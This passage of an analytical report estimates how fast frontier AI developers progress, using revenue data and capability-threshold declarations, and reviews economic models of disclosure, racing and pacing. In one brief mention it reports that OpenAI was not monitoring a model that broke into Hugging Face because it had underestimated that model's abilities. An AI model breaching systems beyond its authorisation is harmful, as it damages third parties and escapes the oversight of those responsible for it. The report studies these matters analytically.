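But revenue growth was rarely close to its average for the year. In February, the best statistical evidence pointed to a slowdown, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled over the next seven weeks. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of adoption. No one could have predicted the size of that burst from the revenue figures up to February.

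On August 27, You and Bye saw signs of a slowdown in the data. Combined revenue at the two companies had nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warned readers not to take these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts were too uncertain. Growth did slow, at least for a while. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's recorded revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second. Its run rate then rose 14 percent in October alone.

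The random-walk model helps estimate how much of this variation was noise. Anthropic's eight intervals imply an average doubling time of 3.5 months and a volatility of about 0.27 doublings per square-root month, very close to the values in the five-threshold example. At that volatility, growth measured over a single month has a typical error of 0.27 doublings, more than the 0.19 doublings Anthropic gained in October. The difference between the fast spring and the slow summer is stronger evidence of a real change in speed. It is about 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual cutoff for statistical significance, before correcting for having chosen the two periods after seeing the data.

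The same model also suggests that Epoch AI's range of 8 to 12-fold was too narrow. Its method treats each figure as scattered around a fixed trend line, so every extra figure makes the trend look more certain. If the shocks accumulate instead, the thirteen months of data available in February support a 90 percent range of roughly 4 to 30-fold a year. (This uses a volatility estimated from the later data too, so nobody could have calculated it at the time.)

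### Announcing when the news is good

Anthropic chose when to publish its figures. The three 2026 announcements that Willison lists accompanied a funding round in February, a deal with Google and Broadcom in April, and another funding round in May. All three fell in the period of fastest growth. The July figure, which showed slower growth, became public through documents seen by Bloomberg, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

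An observer who relied only on those three announcements would have estimated growth at about 120-fold a year and expected revenue of more than $400 billion by the end of October. That doesn't prove Anthropic timed its announcements to make its growth look fast, since fast growth also helps a company raise money, but the effect on the estimate is the same either way.

Readers also noticed missing figures. Anthropic's first prospectus, filed on October 26, left out results for the quarter that ended on September 30, and some people concluded that the company was hiding bad results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely because 26 days was too little time to prepare full statements to the required standard. Anthropic added the results a week later. They showed a slowdown, but that isn't evidence of concealment, and Mowshowitz had already reported most of it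 from press accounts.

### How revenue differs from capability

Revenue is useful for this test because its scale is known. An increase from $30 billion to $47 billion is about 0.65 doublings, whereas the distance between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds is unknown.

Accounts can also confirm the announcements afterwards. Interpolating between Anthropic's announced run rates implies revenue of about $4.0 billion, $11.1 billion and $16.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The company recorded $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. The announcements therefore understated revenue by about 5 percent over the nine months.

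The formula for the run rate probably explains much of the gap. According to Ehsan, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the previous 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The usage part therefore reflects sales from about two weeks earlier, on average. When revenue was doubling every seven weeks, that delay alone would have made this part about 18 percent too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter results are unaudited, so the check is imperfect. Still, Willison had argued in May that the announced figures were credible because misleading investors would be securities fraud and a prospectus would soon expose it. Capability announcements can't be checked against equivalent accounts.

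However, a lack of announcements is easier to interpret for capability thresholds, because developers publish the thresholds in advance. Anthropic did not commit to announcing when its revenue reached $14 billion, $30 billion or $47 billion, so a month without news meant little.

Revenue is also a poor measure of capability. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but cutting a model's price doesn't make it less capable. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people started using them.

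## Correcting for how AI companies declare thresholds

Anthropic's revenue announcements used a known scale, and its accounts later showed they were roughly right. Capability-threshold announcements have neither advantage. The companies define the thresholds, choose when to test for them and decide how sure to be before announcing anything, and each choice shifts the dates. An observer can correct for most of these shifts. The unknown distance between thresholds is the hardest to correct for. The intervals and error estimates below are this report's own calculations.

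### Four declarations

Anthropic ties its thresholds to sets of protections. One set, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is for models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels* and places an *alert threshold* below each one as an early warning.

| Developer and threshold | Crossing date | First notice | Formal declaration | Model release |
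|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Unknown | January 23, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity (Astra) | Unknown | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic, CBRN threshold for ASL-3 (Claude Opus 4) | Unknown | February 2025 | May 2025, as a precaution | May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Not crossed | August 1, 2025 | None | August 2025 |

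The first two dates in the table come from posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. HackerNoob.tips (2026) quotes the January post, which said the company would reach High "soon". Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* dates the second post to February 5. Neither site is a strong source, but OpenAI confirms that it deployed its first High model in February.

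Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The company had ruled out the need for ASL-3 in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned at that model's launch that the next models might require it.

Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the first CBRN level. Three months later, it said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not. An observer who had recorded August 1 as the crossing date would have had to delete it.

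Of the records here, only OpenAI's cybersecurity record has two successive thresholds, so only that record gives an interval. Observers also can't fill the gap by combining different companies' records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tracked cyber abilities in mid-2025 but had no formal threshold for them.

### Choosing dates for Astra

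With exact dates, the interval between High and Critical comes to between 6.0 and 7.3 months.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, January 23 | First notice, August 7 | 6.4 months |
| Formal declaration, February 5 | Formal declaration, September 1 | 6.8 months |
| Formal declaration, February 5 | First notice, August 7 | 6.0 months |
| First notice, January 23 | Formal declaration, September 1 | 7.3 months |

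An interval measured with the same kind of date at both ends is nearly the same length whichever kind is used, because equal reporting lags cancel out. Mixing the two kinds produces both the shortest and the longest intervals, and OpenAI looks 21 percent faster with the shortest than with the longest.

However, it isn't clear which dates mark the same kind of announcement. OpenAI describes the February model only as the first one it "treated as" High, which may be closer to August's "cannot rule out" than to September's confirmation. If so, the right interval is the six months from February to August, even though it runs from a formal declaration to a first notice.

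OpenAI's August notice dates the company's conclusion to "last night", meaning August 6, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to August 7. The one-day discrepancy is negligible over a six-month interval.

The release date is a worse choice because it depends on safeguards as well as capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already slowing Astra's release in August. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28. The next interval will therefore include some deliberate delay, and adding six or seven months to the last date may give a forecast that is too early.

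### Waiting for a release

Most declarations coincide with a product release. Anthropic's came with Claude Opus 4, Google's with Deep Think, and OpenAI's first High rating with a model it deployed the same month. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's latest flagship on September 30, 2026, and described it as "rolling out soon". Google published its account of the model's safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on October 13.

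When a product is delayed, the declaration is delayed too. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that in July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was behind schedule while Gemini 4 was already in training. A gap in Google's declarations that summer would have been weak evidence of what its researchers had running internally.

The correction is to treat the crossing date as a range instead of using the announcement date. The observer knows only that the crossing happened after the company tested the previous model and before it announced the new one. Statisticians call this *interval censoring*, and doctors face it whenever a patient falls ill between two check-ups.

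Suppose a developer tests and releases a model every three months, so it announces each crossing up to three months late. If every delay in that range is equally likely, the delays add a typical error of 1.2 months to each interval. In the five-threshold example, random progress already makes the intervals vary by about 2.2 months, so the delays matter less than that randomness. They matter even less over the whole record, because only the first and last delays affect its total length. Over 24 months, they raise the error in the estimated rate from 18 to 19 percent.

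A change in how long a developer waits to announce a crossing is a bigger source of error. If a developer waited three months to announce one crossing and announced the next immediately, a true six-month interval would appear to last three months, and the developer's speed would seem to have doubled. OpenAI may have shifted slightly toward earlier announcements. If it had said nothing about Astra until the release, the interval from February 5 would have been 6.9 months instead of 6.0. Anyone who sees an apparent acceleration should first check whether the company has started to announce earlier.

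### Declaring before the crossing

When a company declares a threshold as a precaution, the announcement can come before the crossing, which makes the reporting lag negative. Companies have good reason to declare early because protections take time to build. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on ASL-3 because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need it. Google DeepMind includes a safety margin in its decisions for the same reason and treats a model as possibly at a critical level until it can rule that out.

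A mistimed announcement distorts the estimate less when the record is longer. If the developer in the five-threshold example announced its fifth threshold one doubling too early, it would have gained seven doublings in 24 months instead of eight, and its true doubling time would be 3.4 months instead of 3.0. If the record covered only one six-month interval, the same mistake would mean the developer had gained one doubling instead of two, and its true doubling time would be six months.

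An observer can correct for this by recording two dates for each threshold. The last model that the company cleared gives the earliest plausible crossing date, and a confirmed declaration gives the latest. A precautionary notice is evidence that the capability is near the threshold, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often such notices are later confirmed. Of the cases above, OpenAI confirmed its notice for Astra and Google withdrew its notice for Deep Think, but two outcomes are far too few to estimate a useful rate.

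New safeguards are even weaker evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes Google as saying in July that Gemini 3.6 Flash came with stronger protections against CBRN and cyber misuse. But Google DeepMind (2025) says it normally applies protections before models reach critical levels, so an observer should not count these protections as a crossing.

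### Rewriting thresholds

Companies also change the thresholds themselves, often as models get close to them. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, although several made only minor changes. OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, eleven days after it first warned about Astra, that it would revise its Preparedness Framework too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of that framework dates to December 2023.

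Revising a threshold can distort the record of when models reach it, as happened with Google's first CBRN level. In August 2025, the level described a model that gives significant help with scientific protocols to someone with few resources, and so makes a mass-casualty attack substantially easier. By November, it described help to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold under the old version, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one. A plot of the alerts alone would therefore suggest that Google's models had got worse, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on some biology tests.

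Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research at a similar moment. On February 10, 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which in 2025 it had described as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy, which instead defined the threshold in terms of doubling the pace of AI progress.

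Companies may revise thresholds for reasons other than avoiding a crossing. A vague definition causes little trouble until a model comes near it, and Anthropic committed in March 2025 to review its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. But revisions bias the record, because a long interval is more likely than a short one to last until the next revision. If revisions removed every interval longer than eight months in the five-threshold example, about one in six would be lost. The rest would average 5.3 months instead of six, and the developer would look 14 percent faster than it was.

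To avoid this, the observer should keep the interrupted interval, recording it as, for example, nine months without a crossing before the definition changed, and then start a new series. The developer could connect the two series by rating one model under both definitions, much as statistical agencies join an old price index to a new one. Google did part of this for cybersecurity when it reported that Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold after the September 2025 revision.

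### Running out of tests

A test stops measuring progress once a model gets everything right. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so a model twice as capable would have scored the same. OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its stated reason was that Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, not that Astra had reached the maximum score.

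Google also had a cybersecurity test that became too easy to measure much further progress, and then a harder version that was too difficult. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 in November. On the second version, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. We can infer little from that result about how far the model was from solving them, since a model with a 20 percent chance of solving each challenge would still fail all 13 about one time in twenty.

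These limits can make a declaration later or earlier. A developer that needs a harder test before it can confirm a crossing will announce late. Astra's confirmation took 25 days, and the new test was part of the evidence. A developer that wants to rule out a crossing can no longer do so with a perfect score, so it may have to make a precautionary declaration earlier than it otherwise would. If easy tests are becoming uninformative across the industry, declarations will tend to shift from confirmed to precautionary, and intervals that begin with a confirmed declaration and end with a precautionary one will look too short.

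The best correction is to use several tests of different difficulty that some of the same models have taken. If the tests' ranges of difficulty overlap, an observer can use partial scores on the harder tests to estimate the ability of a model that has beaten the easier ones. If they don't overlap, as with Google's two versions, the observer has only a minimum for the model's ability from the easier test and a maximum from the harder one.

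### Using "not reached" statements

Companies also announce that they have not crossed thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists "CCL not reached" or "CCLs not reached" beside every area the company tested. Such a statement limits how fast the developer can have progressed. If its capability was at or above one threshold on one date and below the next threshold on a later date, it gained less than the distance between the two thresholds. In the five-threshold example, a "not reached" statement a year after the fifth threshold would mean less than two doublings that year, so the average doubling time was longer than six months.

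A truthful statement that a threshold has not been reached is much better evidence than silence. A year of silence favours a six-month doubling time over a three-month one by 24 to 1 if the developer would certainly have announced a crossing, but by only about 1.4 to 1 if there is an even chance that it would have hidden one. A truthful "not reached" statement restores the ratio to 24 to 1.

Google's cybersecurity record allows a rough calculation of how fast its models improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold by August 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level in February 2026. Google's models therefore covered less than the distance between the two in at least six months. Google intends this distance to be a "safety buffer" wide enough that a model below the alert threshold won't have a successor above the critical level before the next regular test. If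 Google tested every three months and made the buffer only just wide enough, its models' average speed of improvement was at most half the fastest it had planned for. The September 2025 revision complicates this calculation, since both statements under the new definitions date from November or later.

A "not reached" statement puts an upper limit on progress only for the models that the company tested, which may be well behind the models it has in training. It is also reliable only if the testers got the best out of the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI made a more damaging mistake in 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not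 been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI now automates some parts of the work. This claim is about speed itself, so it limits estimates of progress more directly, and an observer can use it without knowing how the thresholds are spaced. However, Google decides how much acceleration counts as significant.

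### Whether capability has a scale

All of these corrections improve the estimate of how many months pass between thresholds. Calculating a speed also requires knowing how far apart the thresholds are in capability, and some people would object that no such distance exists. Capability has no natural unit as length does, so nobody can say that the step from High to Critical is "twice as big" as the step before it. The dates can't show how big each step is, because stretching or squeezing the capability scale leaves every crossing date unchanged.

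The objection is correct about the dates alone, but an observer can get a scale from elsewhere. The joint benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues assumes that a one-point gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, whether the model is weak or strong. Under that assumption, differences between scores are meaningful, so an observer can compare rates of progress. The assumption might be wrong, but unlike the assumption of equal spacing, it can be tested against data on many models and tests. Converting scores to time horizons also gives the scale a unit that people can understand.

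Placing a company's threshold on that scale is harder. Thresholds describe harm, which depends on the victims as well as the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "hardened" systems, so it rises whenever defenders get better, even if OpenAI doesn't change the wording. Google added a lower set of tracked capability levels in April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that in CBRN the lower level differs from the critical one only in referring to "significant" instead of "severe" harm. Google doesn't explain how far apart the two terms are.

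A single scale may not fit every capability. Between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's models went from solving 4 of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges to solving 11. Over the same three months, they showed no statistically significant change on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, and they solved the same number of challenges about a model's awareness of its own situation. A threshold spacing or speed of progress that fits cybersecurity could be badly wrong for biology.

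### What declarations add to benchmarks

For OpenAI, suppose the observer is 90 percent sure that High and Critical are between one and four doublings apart, with two as the best guess. Two doublings in the 6.4 months between first notices would mean a doubling time of about 3.2 months. The 90 percent range runs from a little over one month to more than eight, after allowing for uncertainty in the spacing, release delays of up to three months, and the random progress in the five-threshold example.

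Public benchmarks measure the speed of progress much more precisely than the declarations do. Time horizons doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI found faster progress once reasoning models appeared. Both findings fall inside the range from the declarations, as would almost any rate seriously proposed. If benchmarks give the rate to within about 20 percent, adding OpenAI's two declarations reduces the error to 19 percent. Even if OpenAI published the exact spacing, the error would only fall to about 18 percent. These estimates treat the two sources as independent, which overstates how much the declarations add, because the same lucky or unlucky months affect both.

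The observer would do better to reverse the calculation and use the benchmark trend to estimate the spacing between thresholds. If the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models doubled every five months, High and Critical are about 1.3 doublings apart. If they doubled every three months, the gap is about 2.1 doublings. This estimate could help with the next threshold, provided OpenAI's revision of the framework doesn't change the definitions.

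Model cards often contain better evidence of the speed of progress than the threshold results they report. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored against human solutions, Google reported 0.96 for Deep Think in August 2025, 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro in November and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The scores rose, but the threshold result was "not reached" all three times. Part of the last increase may come from testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in its slower Deep Think mode.

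Declarations are more useful to observers who already follow benchmarks when they cover something the benchmarks can't yet show. OpenAI warned about Astra 27 days before releasing it, when outsiders had no scores for the model. In biology, Google withholds the details of the attacks it tests for, so its threshold declaration may be the only result the public gets.

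## Deciding who should learn the speed

Whether outsiders should be able to learn a developer's speed depends on what they would do with that information. A software maker that learns an AI developer is moving fast can patch its products sooner, but a competitor may cut its own testing short. Economists have modelled both responses, and their results depend mainly on whether the competitor thinks it can still catch up and whether the companies are trying to slow down together.

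### When a warning makes a rival hurry

Ding's model has a laboratory, a rival and a group of defenders. Only the laboratory knows whether its tests have found a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and what it would cost to report the finding (for example, to get outside validation or remove sensitive details). It can issue a public warning only if it has verifiable evidence of the danger. If it does issue one, the defenders patch whatever is vulnerable, and the patches work equally well whether or not the laboratory's research is advanced. The rival sees only whether there was a warning, then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings its next investment forward.

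A warning confirms a danger, which makes hurrying riskier for the rival too. But it is also a sign of the laboratory's progress, and the rival gains more from hurrying when there is a lead to contest. In Ding's numerical example, hurrying after a warning lowers the rival's payoff by 6 units, half of them because of the confirmed danger. It also raises the payoff by 10 units, but only if the laboratory is advanced. The rival therefore benefits on average from hurrying if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60 percent.

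Among laboratories that find a danger in the example, 70 percent are advanced. If they all had to report, the rival would hurry after every warning. But reporting is voluntary, and a chase costs an advanced laboratory three times as much as it costs the others, because it has a lead to lose. When a public report is worth 4 units to a laboratory, advanced ones therefore report only 18 percent of their dangerous findings, while the others report 28 percent. As a result, only 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival is indifferent between hurrying and waiting. It hurries after 60.6 percent of warnings. (The two percentages are close only by coincidence.)

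The rival settles at that rate because it would return to it after any change. If the rival hurried more often, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent, and the remaining warnings wouldn't be worth hurrying for. If it hurried less often, more of the advanced laboratories would issue warnings, and hurrying would become worthwhile again.

This is also why paying laboratories to report can backfire. A subsidy encourages advanced laboratories to report, and if the rival chased no more often than before, enough of them would do so to make chasing every warning profitable. The rival therefore chases more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to bring their share of warnings back to 60 percent. The subsidy produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to start a chase, but it doesn't change the rival's belief about who is behind a warning. An official who checked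 only the accuracy of the warnings and the mix of reporters would find no problem.

In the example, warnings reduce the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points when a report is worth 4 units. When a larger subsidy raises that value to 7 units, the rival hurries after every warning, and warnings increase the probability by 0.077 percentage points. The safest value is about 2.5 units. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about firms competing to invest first in a risky project. Promoting disclosure uniformly can backfire when competition is severe, and a moderate subsidy works best.

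Ding proposes adding a confidential channel that defenders can see and the rival cannot. It reaches fewer defenders, so in the example a confidential report prevents only two thirds as much harm as a public one and is worth 3.75 units to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory now gains 0.25 units by going public and loses 3 if the rival chases it. It will go public only if the chance of a chase is no more than 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent, and the rival now chases at that rate. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report now do so confidentially, which keeps their share of public warnings at 60 percent.

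The laboratories also report more of their dangerous findings, with advanced ones now reporting 31 percent and the others 33 percent. The reduction in accident probability grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points. Ding's formulas give a reduction of 0.125 points for a confidential channel with no public warnings, so confidential reporting provides most of the benefit in this example even though it reaches fewer people.

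These numbers are illustrative and assume that the confidential channel never leaks. Real cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can redirect a rival. OpenAI has said that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

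### What a second warning would add

The laboratory in Ding's paper warns at most once, so the rival never sees an interval between warnings. The formulas for crossing dates allow a rough extension to several warnings, which isn't part of the paper. Suppose an advanced laboratory doubles its capability every three months, any other laboratory does so every six, and warnings mark thresholds two doublings apart, as in the five-threshold example. After the first warning, the rival puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60 percent.

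If the second warning comes six months after the first, that chance rises to 79 percent, and the rival clearly does better to hurry. If it comes after twelve months, the chance falls to 19 percent, and the rival does better to keep to its schedule. At eight months, the two choices are equally good. The date of the second warning can therefore determine whether the rival hurries, even if the danger it describes is no worse than the first.

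A fast laboratory that understood this would have a reason to delay its second warning until the eight months had passed, or never to issue it. A rival that expected such delays would treat a late warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory was slow. The rival's beliefs would therefore probably change by less than these figures, but defenders would get some warnings late and others not at all. The first warning would also hurt the laboratory more than it does in Ding's model, because the rival could measure the time that had passed since it was issued.

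A confidential channel would help here too. If the laboratory sent its second report to defenders alone, the rival would know only the date of the first. The rival would know that the channel existed, so it couldn't safely treat the lack of a second public report as a sign of slow progress.

### When a rival gives up instead

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made the first can prove it without giving away any technical secrets. If its rival hasn't made a breakthrough yet, the news discourages the rival, which then works less. If the rival has made one, it works harder because it now knows the two firms are level.

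The firm has to decide without knowing which rival it faces. In Kocourek's numerical results, the firm reveals its success immediately when breakthroughs take a long time, because the rival is probably still far from one. It never reveals its success when breakthroughs come quickly, and in between, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first. A leading AI company crosses thresholds every few months, which looks more like the quick case, where secrecy is the better strategy.

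In Gill's (2004) *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, the rival can also drop out. Publishing an intermediate result shows that the leader intends to finish, which may persuade the rival to quit if finishing is expensive. If finishing is cheap, the rival will continue anyway, so the leader keeps quiet. Even a leader that could scare off its rival may hide its best results, because the published details would help the rival too much. That risk is smaller for threshold announcements, which contain few details to copy.

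*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that succeeds early publishes and takes the credit, while one that succeeds late keeps quiet, hoping its rival is about to give up. If AI developers behaved this way, the public record would contain mostly quick successes, and an estimate of the speed of progress based on it would be too high.

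A bigger lead prompts a rival to pursue if it raises the rival's gain from extra effort, and deters the rival if it lowers that gain. Ding assumes that the lead is contestable, so the gain rises. If the lead were insurmountable, the gain would fall, and advanced laboratories would be more eager than others to report.

A developer's speed is often better evidence than its capability level of whether a rival can catch up. Suppose a rival that doubles its capability every three months learns that another developer is one doubling ahead. If the leader is equally fast, the rival can catch up in nine months by working a third faster. If the leader doubles every six weeks, the rival would have to double its own speed to stop falling further behind, and it might well give up. If the leader doubles only once a year, the rival will catch up in four months without speeding up. A developer therefore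 risks most by showing its speed to rivals that are about as fast as it is. This fits patent-race models, in which firms tend to work hardest when they are level.

### Why companies that want to slow down need to see each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero up to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Until that happens, a company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

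The two companies might race, with both going at full speed, or pace, with both advancing only as fast as safety does. If the risk of disaster is low enough, pacing can't last, because either company can do better by breaking away. If the risk is high enough, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. At risk levels in between, either racing or pacing can last, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

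Hidden progress does damage in that middle range. Suppose outsiders learn what a model can do only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too. A longer lag means a larger lead, so pacing survives only if the lag is below some limit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that face a greater danger can tolerate much more secrecy before cooperation fails. With a constant disaster risk above the safety line and the profit, discount and safety rates from one of their illustrations, pacing is possible but not guaranteed at risks between 0.5 and 1 in the model's units. Solving their equation for the longest tolerable lag gives about 0.09 time units at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. The time units don't correspond to months,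 but the ratios between the lags are informative.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having evaluators from an organization such as METR work inside the company. Visibility makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that trust also matters. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again, and if each company thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

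Announcement dates alone would be a slow way to police an agreement. Suppose two developers in the position of the five-threshold example agree to slow from doubling their capability every three months to every six, and one secretly keeps its old speed. Even if the cheater announces every crossing promptly, it will typically be one doubling ahead of the agreed pace by its next announcement, and a single interval is weak evidence of cheating. Telling the two speeds apart reliably takes about 25 months, and by then the cheater could have a lead of more than four doublings, or about 18-fold. The other developer would probably act on weaker evidence, but it would do much better with an inspector who could see the training runs.

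This is consistent with Ding's model, in which the rival has no agreement to protect and so can only ignore a lead or chase it. The companies Fudenberg and Koh describe can use the same information to check that restraint is mutual. Showing a rival the speed can therefore be dangerous or useful, depending on whether there is a real prospect of slowing down together.

### What the pacing proposals would measure

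Some industry leaders say they want such an arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He proposed that every leading company take in embedded evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and pledged that Anthropic would accept them without waiting for others. His summary of the plan gives no unit or number for the rate it would limit. He gives a figure only for the time he hopes to gain, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

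Supporters of the earlier open letter on pacing had the same difficulty. One of them, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had no idea how to measure the speed limit. Another, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more specific. It lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

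A waiting period is easy for an inspector to check because it only requires comparing dates. However, it limits only how soon a company can use a model for research, not how much better that model is than the last, so two companies could both wait 60 days and still progress at very different speeds.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. On that definition, the dates when developers cross that level are the measure of pace, and any government or treaty partner enforcing the limit would have to know them.

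Critics have mostly objected that the waiting period would achieve too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Lifland would prefer a longer wait, limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and a pause while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

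Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, the likely delay in both is well below the year or two Amodei wanted.

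Other objections concern who would be in charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports several of the legal proposals but objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve the field's standards, because that also pushes other companies to race faster. Both objections are reasons to have someone other than the leading developer measure the pace.

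### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people respond to a competitor's progress. In the experiment, 338 participants played a simplified AI race in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

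Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A separate measure of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

They then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

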